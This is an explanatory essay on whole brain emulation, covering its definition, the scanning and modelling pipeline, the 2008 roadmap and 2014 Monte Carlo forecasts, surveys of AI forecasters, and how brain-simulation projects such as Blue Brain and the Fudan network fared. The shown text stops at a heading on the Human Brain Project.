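# Why brain emulation dropped out of AI forecasts, and whether brain mapping brings it back

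## What is whole brain emulation, and what would building one require?

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail and running a faithful model of it on a computer. Science fiction usually calls it mind uploading. Nobody has done it for any animal, though researchers have built rough models that include nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly. From about 2008 to 2014, a group of forecasters treated it as a serious candidate for the first human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. AI forecasters now hardly mention it, but brain mapping has advanced quickly. Whether that should bring emulation back into forecasts depends first on what an emulation is and how much it requires beyond a map.

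### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University the year before. In this usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. The term comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run an old machine's programs by reproducing what the old processor and memory did to each bit, without reproducing the electronics underneath.

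A footnote in the roadmap puts this into symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries one state to the next and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A computer model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, give or take a relabelling of the states. Read strictly, this asks too much. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny starting errors grow until model and brain part ways. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own random noise and its behaviour is something the original might have done.

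*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also makes this distinction, using the example of a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model would learn the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

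A fuller record would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime's recordable experience amounts to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, each with its own strength, and about 10^22 possible pairs of neurons. Unless the wiring is very regular, just listing which pairs connect, without their strengths, would take more than ten times as many bits as the lifetime's record.

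A project's label is a poor guide to the kind of model it will produce. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a first round in which participants watch and listen to natural scenes while scanners record their brain activity. These scanners cannot detect single neurons or the connections between them, so the result will be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions are.

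### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branching fibres, called dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a single fibre, the axon, carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down the axon.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuron in a mammal's brain forms between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses, which differ in strength.

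A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses between them. Connectomics is the work of making these maps. Each map shows a single moment, but synapses and wiring change with activity, which is called plasticity. Some changes take minutes, while the regrowth of axons and dendrites can take days or weeks. Learning and memory depend on plasticity, so a model that copies the synapses of one moment and never changes them cannot learn.

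### From living brain to running model

Researchers first record neurons in a living animal, using either electrodes, which detect individual spikes from hundreds or a few thousand cells, or calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons engineered to glow when active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond, which distinguishes causation from correlation. They later use the recordings to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. The main limitation is coverage. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment in any species that recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish, half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans* and around 1 percent of the brain in mice.

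After the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through its brain to preserve the tissue's structure, a step called fixation. They remove the brain, stain it so that the cell membranes stand out, and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick.

The next step is imaging, which has to resolve axons as thin as about 50 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so most laboratories use electron microscopes and aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve the synapses. It can also show labelled proteins, which electron microscopy mostly misses.

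Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, a step called segmentation. An axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 consecutive images, so even rare mistakes matter. The software may split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. People still do much of the work of correcting these errors, called proofreading, by hand. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron, though newer AI tools are cutting those times.

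The finished connectome shows which neurons connect. To run it, modellers need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and numbers to put into them. One of the simplest choices, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a single point with a voltage u:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t).

Input current I raises the voltage u, and the leak pulls it back towards its resting value u_rest at a speed set by the time constant τ. R is the membrane's electrical resistance. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the channels through which charged atoms flow. Such a model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters. Recordings alone rarely determine their values, since quite different values can reproduce the same activity. For mammals, whose brains nobody can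 record in full, modellers would have to work out much of the behaviour of neurons and synapses from anatomy and molecules.

Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, virtual or robotic. Sensory signals drive the model, its output moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next. Researchers can then compare the model with the animal's behaviour and with recordings they didn't use to fit it. People disagree about how exact the body must be. Learned movements are suited to the limbs they were learned with, and hormones shape mood and drives, which are reasons to copy the original body closely. But people who lose limbs or receive new organs keep their memories and identity.

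### Why the scan destroys the brain

Synapses are too small and too deep to map with any instrument that leaves the brain alive. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can make out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. In magnetic resonance imaging, the drift of water molecules blurs everything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of a thin axon. X-rays penetrate well, but the dose needed to resolve details of 50 nanometres kills the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered swarms of nanomachines that would map the brain from inside, but judged that too little was known about how they would interact with living tissue to say whether this could work. Their roadmap assumes that the brain is already dead when it is scanned, so any recording of its activity has to be made beforehand, and nobody can go back to the living brain for something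 the scan missed.

### How much detail is enough?

The roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels, from the coarsest to the finest.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
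| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where these complexes sit inside the cell |
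| 10. Single molecules | Also the positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels further down the table require far more data and computing power but less theory, because physicists understand the mechanics of molecules far better than anyone understands what a brain region computes. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough. Two hoped a coarser model would do, and two suspected parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

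A brain emulation can work without simulating individual atoms only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect large-scale ones only in aggregate. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict a laser's light without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Nobody knows which level is enough. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as open, along with the roles of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and of the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on connections and synaptic strengths, but the group reached no consensus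 on how fine a scan would have to be to read a memory out. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a working emulation was about 40 percent. Their estimates of the chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode any memories clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, which looks more like two camps than a shared uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, so the results may overrepresent those already interested in the subject.

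There is no agreed level of detail that an emulation must reach, so what counts as one is partly a matter of choice. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. Schons also asks for a verified wiring diagram, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. No existing model comes close to meeting all of these requirements.

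### From worm to human

*C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, has 302 neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, puts the count at 140,000 for the fruit fly, 70 million for the mouse and 86 billion for a human. The fly therefore has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Laboratories have complete connectomes of the worm and the fly, but have mapped only pieces of the mouse and human brains.

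Moving from a fly brain to a mouse brain makes recording harder, and it increases the work of proofreading by more than the neuron counts suggest, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, but if every mouse neuron took the 40 hours that Schons gives for a complex one, proofreading the brain by hand would take some 50,000 times as much labour.

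### A generic human or a particular one

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two goals that popular accounts of uploading tend to conflate. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of normal human behaviour and could learn as people do, but it would not be anyone in particular. An individual emulation would reproduce one person's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing for this in animals. Researchers would train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responds as the animal learned to.

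A generic human brain would be easier to emulate than a particular person's, because modellers could fill gaps in one brain's data with measurements from others, much as the first worm connectome combined data from several animals. They could not do this when copying a particular person, because the details that make someone who they are differ from brain to brain. A generic emulation would be enough for AI, provided it could learn to do people's work.

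### Why a forecaster of AI might care

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, most often human level. Pace, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes timelines from how fast events would move afterwards. Forecasters usually state a timeline as probabilities by year. For example, in a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, a model based on whole brain emulation gives a 25 percent chance of transformative or human-level AI by 2050 and 88 percent by 2100.

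Emulation could matter to such a forecast because it might produce human-level AI without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders would need a full list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. They would also need some theory to tell which data matter, but far less than a full account of thought. In 2008 this also seemed to make emulation easier to forecast than AI. Nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. For emulation, one could estimate the scanning and computing required at each level of detail, extend the trends in both, and calculate the earliest year a human emulation would be affordable.

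## Why did some forecasters expect emulation to be the first human-level AI?

Some forecasters expected emulation to come first because it looked like a very large engineering project, while designing an intelligent machine from scratch seemed to require ideas that nobody had come up with yet.

Emulation was a familiar proposal well before 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis, a 1989 report on mapping brains with electron microscopes and image-analysis software. Merkle predicted that a complete map of the connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Mind Children*, which describes software replacing a conscious brain one neuron at a time. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of how copyable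 minds would change the economy. The 2008 roadmap then estimated dates for emulation at several levels of detail.

### The roadmap's premises

The argument begins with the claim that whatever a brain does to turn inputs into behaviour is a computation. This claim relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, a conjecture that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that a physical system can. If this is true, every brain's activity can be reproduced by some program. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument would still hold if a brain contained processes that no computer can reproduce, as long as those processes made no difference to behaviour. They also warn that, even if the thesis is true, such a program might take too long to run on a real computer.

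An emulation that could do any ordinary human job would count as human-level AI under most definitions, so AI forecasters can mostly leave aside whether it would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom think that building one would not depend on any strong assumption about the nature of the mind.

The next claim is that builders need to understand only the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them. For example, some neuroscientists suspect that neurons firing in rhythm bind the separate features of an object into a single perception. A modeller who had never heard of this theory would still reproduce the rhythm if it arises from the properties of neurons and their connections and the model gets those right. This works only if the brain has scale separation and researchers can understand its components well enough to model them accurately. Sandberg and Bostrom list both as assumptions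 to be tested by trying to emulate small systems.

In 2008 researchers had not yet identified all of the brain's signaling chemicals. They knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, as well as 150 to 200 receptors whose matching chemical was unknown. Laboratories were matching seven or eight of these receptors a year, and at that rate they would finish in about 20 years and find some 50 new transmitters. Evidence like this made emulation look tractable, because the list of chemicals was long but apparently finite. Learning what a chemical does to a circuit is much harder than learning that it exists, though, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it a sizeable challenge.

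They also claimed that the necessary tools showed visible trends of improvement. The claim was most convincing for computers, because consumers and businesses were paying for faster machines regardless of interest in brain emulation. Microscopy and image processing depended on research grants and niche markets, so their funding was smaller and less steady. Some of the work, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or working out a neuron's function from its image, had hardly any other use. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this work the hardest to forecast, because few researchers were doing it and little was driving it forward.

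They were still optimistic overall. They thought a model at the level of neurons and synapses would need only modest gains in microscope resolution, as well as more automation and a concerted effort to infer function from structure. They expected the main constraints to be computing power and the money for large scanning facilities, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

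The last premise was that AI research had no such measure of its distance from success. This makes emulation easier to forecast, but it doesn't show that emulation will arrive sooner. If nobody can tell how far off AI is, it could be ten years away or two hundred. A date for emulation would then be a latest date for human-level AI, because emulation would produce it even if AI research stalled. To conclude that emulation will come first, one must also believe that AI research is a long way from success.

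Sandberg and Bostrom did not take that extra step. They wrote that AI might overtake emulation, and that human-level AI would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains. They also saw that an unfinished emulation project might help AI researchers. If the circuits and learning rules of the cortex turned out to be an efficient general learning system, AI researchers could use them without copying a whole brain.

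### How the roadmap arrived at its dates

The dates come from a short calculation. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in a human brain by the arithmetic needed to update each part, and then by the number of updates per second. The result is the speed, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), at which a computer could run the brain in real time. At the electrophysiology level, which tracks voltages and currents within each cell, they assumed 10^15 compartments, 10^3 operations per update and 10^4 updates per second:

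10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

They then estimated when $1 million would buy that speed, which would require 10^16 FLOP/s per dollar. In 2007 ordinary commercial computers delivered about 2.3 million FLOP/s per dollar, and that figure was growing tenfold every 6.4 years. Closing the gap of about 9.6 factors of ten would therefore take some 61 years, until 2068.

Supercomputers were improving faster, tenfold every 3.7 years, because their builders kept adding processors. The roadmap gives a date of 2033 on this trend. It labels the column of dates "$1 million", but they fit a machine costing about $100 million. That was the price of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which ran at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A $1 million machine on the same trend would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2041.

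The table gives the roadmap's printed figures for five levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Earliest date, ordinary computers | Earliest date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteome | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

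For spiking networks, the roadmap's factors (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 10^3 updates per second) multiply to 10^19 rather than the printed 10^18. Correcting this would delay the two dates by about six and four years. Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers debatable, but pointed out that because computers were improving exponentially, needing ten times as much computing power would delay emulation by only about five years.

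The choice of level matters much more. Moving from spiking networks to electrophysiology adds 14 years on the faster trend and 26 on the slower one. If emulation required tracking single molecules, it would not be feasible this century on either trend.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. On the slower trend, only a very well-funded project would achieve human emulation by then. A $1 billion budget brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049.

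These dates are for hardware alone. They assume that Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computing, continues unchanged, and that somebody has already scanned a brain and turned the scan into a working model. The roadmap gives no dates for the scanning or the modeling, so its hardware dates are better read as lower bounds than as a forecast of when emulation would happen.

### Adding scanning and neuroscience

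Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) tried to include the missing steps. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of outcomes.

Each run starts by drawing at random a required level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a future path for the price of computing, fitted to historical data. These determine the year a project could afford fast enough hardware.

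Next, the run picks a year within the following three decades when large-scale scanning research begins in earnest. Developing the scanner takes around ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, a guess based on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome. Turning a scan into a working model has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate, because nobody would know which past projects it resembled until much of the work was done. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

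T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. If emulation ever arrives, the chance that it does so by 2053 is 25 percent, rising to 50 percent by 2064 and 75 percent by 2080. The chance that it arrives before 2040 is 2.4 percent. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough, so only about 40 percent of all runs had produced an emulation by 2064. Even that figure is optimistic, because the model assumes that neuroscientists can eventually work out how to interpret a scan.

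Hardware came last in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will emulate small animals first and larger ones as computing prices fall. If neuroscience comes last, the field might seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computing is already cheap. Sandberg estimated that an emulation would become economically competitive with a human worker at around $1 million. In some of his runs, $1 million could buy billions of emulations on the day the method first worked, though he was unsure how much weight such extreme cases deserve. The possibility of abrupt change helps explain why forecasters paid attention to a technology they thought was decades away.

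People often quote a median of 2059 instead of 2064. The 2059 figure comes from an earlier version of the model, which used a different set of historical computing prices. Hanson repeated that figure when he discussed the paper. The earlier version also gave a 10 percent chance of emulation before 2040.

Hanson objected mainly to how the model treats the price of computing. It fits an S-shaped curve to past prices, so the price falls for a while and then levels off permanently. In the version Hanson read, prices nearly reach this floor by about 2040. In many runs it would therefore always be cheaper to grow a brain in a womb than to build a machine that did the same computation. He found this wildly implausible, since biological brains seem far from the most efficient design possible. He also objected that the budget for an emulation project never grows, which amounts to assuming that economic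 growth will stop.

Sandberg's revised paper includes a test in which prices fall exponentially with no floor. This delays the median date for emulation to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record follows the slow long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000.

| Assumption about computing prices | Runs where hardware never suffices | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
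|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, revised price data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-curve, earlier price data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Exponential, no floor | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The years in the table include only runs that succeed, so the earlier data give an earlier median even though more than half of the runs using those data fail.

A steeper exponential would bring the dates forward again, but the modeller would have to choose the year the faster trend begins. Sandberg points out that choosing that year freely can produce almost any rate of progress. He described the whole model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, useful mainly because other people can see and change them. The choice of curve alone accounts for the gap between 2064 and 2115, which supports his caution.

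### How widely did people hold this view?

Emulation was never the leading forecast among AI researchers. It had much more support in a small community of futurists, philosophers and AI researchers who met at conferences in Oxford and argued on forums such as LessWrong, but it was a minority view even there. Most planning for the risks of advanced AI already assumed that designed AI would arrive first.

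The most direct evidence is a January 2011 poll of people attending a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). Thirty-five people responded, about 41 percent of those asked. Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the 32 people who answered a question about how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain, 8 expected an emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial.

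With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split. Still, it shows that this group took emulation seriously. Another question asked what milestone would mean human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away, and about a third of the replies mentioned emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. But the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, run by the institute that had published the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with great caution.

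A broader survey followed in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents chose from a list any number of approaches that "might contribute the most" to machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Emulation got 29 percent, the same as evolutionary algorithms. Cognitive science got 48 percent, algorithms revealed by neuroscience 42 percent and artificial neural networks 40 percent.

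The groups disagreed sharply about emulation. Among respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task, 46 percent chose it. None of the most cited AI authors did, though only 29 of the 100 in that group replied. A few of the others may have favoured emulation, but widespread support seems unlikely. The AGI respondents who chose emulation numbered about 33, roughly two-thirds of everyone in the survey who chose it. They had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted in Oxford.

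The 46 percent who chose emulation were answering a question about what might contribute to human-level AI. Some may have chosen it because brain research might help AI designers, without expecting emulation to come first. In the 2011 poll, which was about the first human-level machine, one in four chose emulation.

The survey's median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence, by any route, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most cited authors, the median was 2050. Sandberg's model put the midpoint for emulation at 2064, even assuming emulation is feasible. If the survey and the model were both roughly right, another approach would probably reach human-level intelligence before emulation did.

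Hanson, the most prominent advocate of the view that emulation would come first, rejected the earlier dates for AI. He had been writing about the consequences of emulation since 1994. His essay "Emulations Go Foom" appears in a book-length debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated workers, which he expected within about a century. To judge how far off designed AI was, he had asked researchers how much of the way to human ability their specialty had come in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

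This supplies the premise that the roadmap left out. If designed AI is centuries away and emulation is about one century away, emulation comes first even if the roadmap's dates are decades too early. The extrapolation is the weak point, because Hanson's informal sample was small and his method assumes that researchers can judge what fraction of the distance they have covered and that the pace will not change. The roadmap had favoured forecasting emulation because nobody could measure that distance for designed AI.

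Other writers took emulation seriously without ranking it first. In 2011 and 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were preparing a long essay about machines that could rapidly improve themselves. One instalment, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, groups emulation and designed AI together as "digital intelligence" and argues that there is a significant probability of creating some form of it within a century. They thought emulation might be the more predictable form, because it would depend mostly on scaling up existing microscopes and brain simulations. Their argument didn't depend on emulation coming first, since either kind of machine could be copied and run on more hardware.

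Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise presents emulation as one of several routes to machines that greatly exceed human abilities. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom thought incremental progress could deliver the necessary scanning, image interpretation and hardware by very roughly mid-century. But he regarded AI as the likelier route to superintelligence. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of the book, Brundage describes Bostrom as defending AI as the most plausible route. Brundage compares AI there with enhancing human thinking, so the review doesn't settle how Bostrom compared AI with emulation.

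Part of Bostrom's interest in emulation concerned safety. A later summary in the same series, *Superintelligence 27*, lists reasons it might be better for emulations to arrive before designed AI. People understand human minds better than they would understand an alien one, an emulation might inherit human values, and the change might be more gradual. Bostrom had doubts about each of these. A crude emulation might function without preserving the values of the person it copied, and people's values are not always good. The world might also face a second upheaval when the emulations, or the humans who ran them, built designed AI. He thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but was unsure whether it would reduce the risk overall.

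He was more direct about the likely order in a September 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He wrote that nobody knew which route would succeed first, and that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. However, he expected work on emulation to lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing its biology in full. He thought this would probably happen before anyone had produced even a crude, distorted emulation of a human mind.

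## What happened to the projects that tried to simulate brains?

The large simulation projects missed their targets, even though computers improved at roughly the slower of the roadmap's two rates and researchers have now run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Several smaller attempts to model a worm whose wiring biologists published in 1986 also missed their targets.

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

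The roadmap's estimate for a spiking model of the human brain was 10^18 FLOP/s. For a project with $1 billion instead of $1 million, Sandberg and Bostrom move the date based on ordinary computers 19.1 years earlier, from 2042 to 2023, and the date based on supercomputers 11.1 years earlier, from 2019 to 2008.

The 2008 date can't be right, because Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer that year, ran at about a thousandth of the required speed. The supercomputer dates fit a $100 million machine, so a $1 billion budget should bring the date forward by only 3.7 years, from about 2019 to about 2015.

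In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first computer to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. The slower trend missed that date by about a year and the faster one by about seven. Frontier cost about $600 million and delivered about 180 times as much computing per dollar as Roadrunner had 14 years earlier. That is a tenfold improvement every 6.2 years, close to the roadmap's slower rate of 6.4 years.

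Chip prices give a less clear result. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, sold for roughly $30,000, so $1 million bought about 33 of them. Together they could do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 32-bit precision, or 3 × 10^16 at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Gaming cards bought for $1 million could do about 5 × 10^16 32-bit operations per second, but they had less memory and slower links between cards.

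| Test | Slower trend | Faster trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 billion or less | 2023 | About 2015 | 2022 |
| Speed that $1 million buys in 2023 | About 10^15 FLOP/s | About 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, depending on chip and precision |

Complete machines followed the slower trend, while cheap chips came closer to the faster one. The roadmap had noted in a footnote that graphics chips might make emulation far cheaper if brain models could run on them. But a brain model needs memory and fast communication as well as arithmetic, so the price of a complete machine is the better guide. For an electrophysiological model, that points to the roadmap's 2049 date, which already assumes a $1 billion budget.

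### A network the size of a human brain

The number of neurons had stopped being a barrier before the roadmap appeared. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. The cluster could not store that many connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. One second of activity took 50 days to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the method ill suited to emulation, which has to store the connections of a real brain.

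The closest successor is a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is for the higher firing rate.

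The wiring came from brain scans of one of the paper's authors. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. They used diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. Diffusion imaging cannot show which way signals travel along a bundle. The program assigned individual connections at random according to these probabilities.

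Each neuron was a simple leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The network averaged about 560 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron can have 10,000. Lu and colleagues estimate that simulating ten times as many synapses would take about nine times as much hardware. They left out the delay when a signal crosses a synapse, many types of receptors and ion channels, and all learning.

To set the synapse strengths, the team first adjusted a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its activity matched the volunteer's brain scans at rest. They then used the same statistical settings for the full network. The match at rest was close, with an average correlation of 0.93, but this mostly measures how well the fitting worked.

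In a second, more informative test, the volunteer looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. In place of the pictures, the researchers gave the model's primary visual cortex an input, worked out from his scans, that would reproduce the activity in his own, and let the signals spread. Across the whole brain, the correlation between the model's activity and his fell to 0.53. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings over 30 trials, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

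Some information about the pictures evidently spread through the network in a realistic way. But a scan-based model that averages over millions of neurons could match scans without getting any individual neuron right. In the roadmap's terms this is a simulation, and it shows that large computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. The speed was limited mainly by communication between processors, which spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Schons estimates that a human-scale model of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 current processors and would still have this problem.

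### Blue Brain

The best-known attempt to build a more realistic model was Blue Brain, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It began in 2005, when IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss university, agreed to simulate brain tissue on IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The project started with a cortical column, a small unit of cortex that the team modelled with about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses.

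Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, describes a public dispute between two of the projects. In a 2009 lecture, Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. Dharmendra Modha, who ran a competing project at IBM, had claimed a simulation of a mouse's brain in 2007, and later in 2009 he announced one of a cat's. Markram sent IBM's chief technology officer an angry letter and copied in reporters. He called the announcement a scam and said the model was "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation".

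Markram had a point about realism. His group had measured the electrical behaviour of many types of cortical neuron and modelled each type with hundreds of compartments per cell, while Modha's neurons were much simpler. But Seung thought the accusation also undermined Markram's own project, because neither man had said how to tell whether a simulation was succeeding, and solving a huge number of equations doesn't show that it is.

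Blue Brain also had no connectome, since nobody had mapped any cortex in enough detail. It relied on Peters' rule, which assumes that wherever an axon touches a dendrite, a synapse forms with some fixed probability. Researchers had already found exceptions to the rule, and Seung expected them to find many more.

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a human brain. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists what it had produced: software that can build models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically, detailed models of most of the mouse brain, simplified models of the lesser-known regions, and an open platform for other researchers. Its *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons, 88 billion synapses and more than 280 papers.

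The Blue Brain Project modeled as many neurons as a whole mouse brain has, but algorithms generated the cells' shapes and the connections between them. The project itself describes its models as averages rather than copies of a specific brain. They could help researchers test ideas about cortical tissue, but they do not contain anything that a particular mouse learned.

### The Human Brain Project

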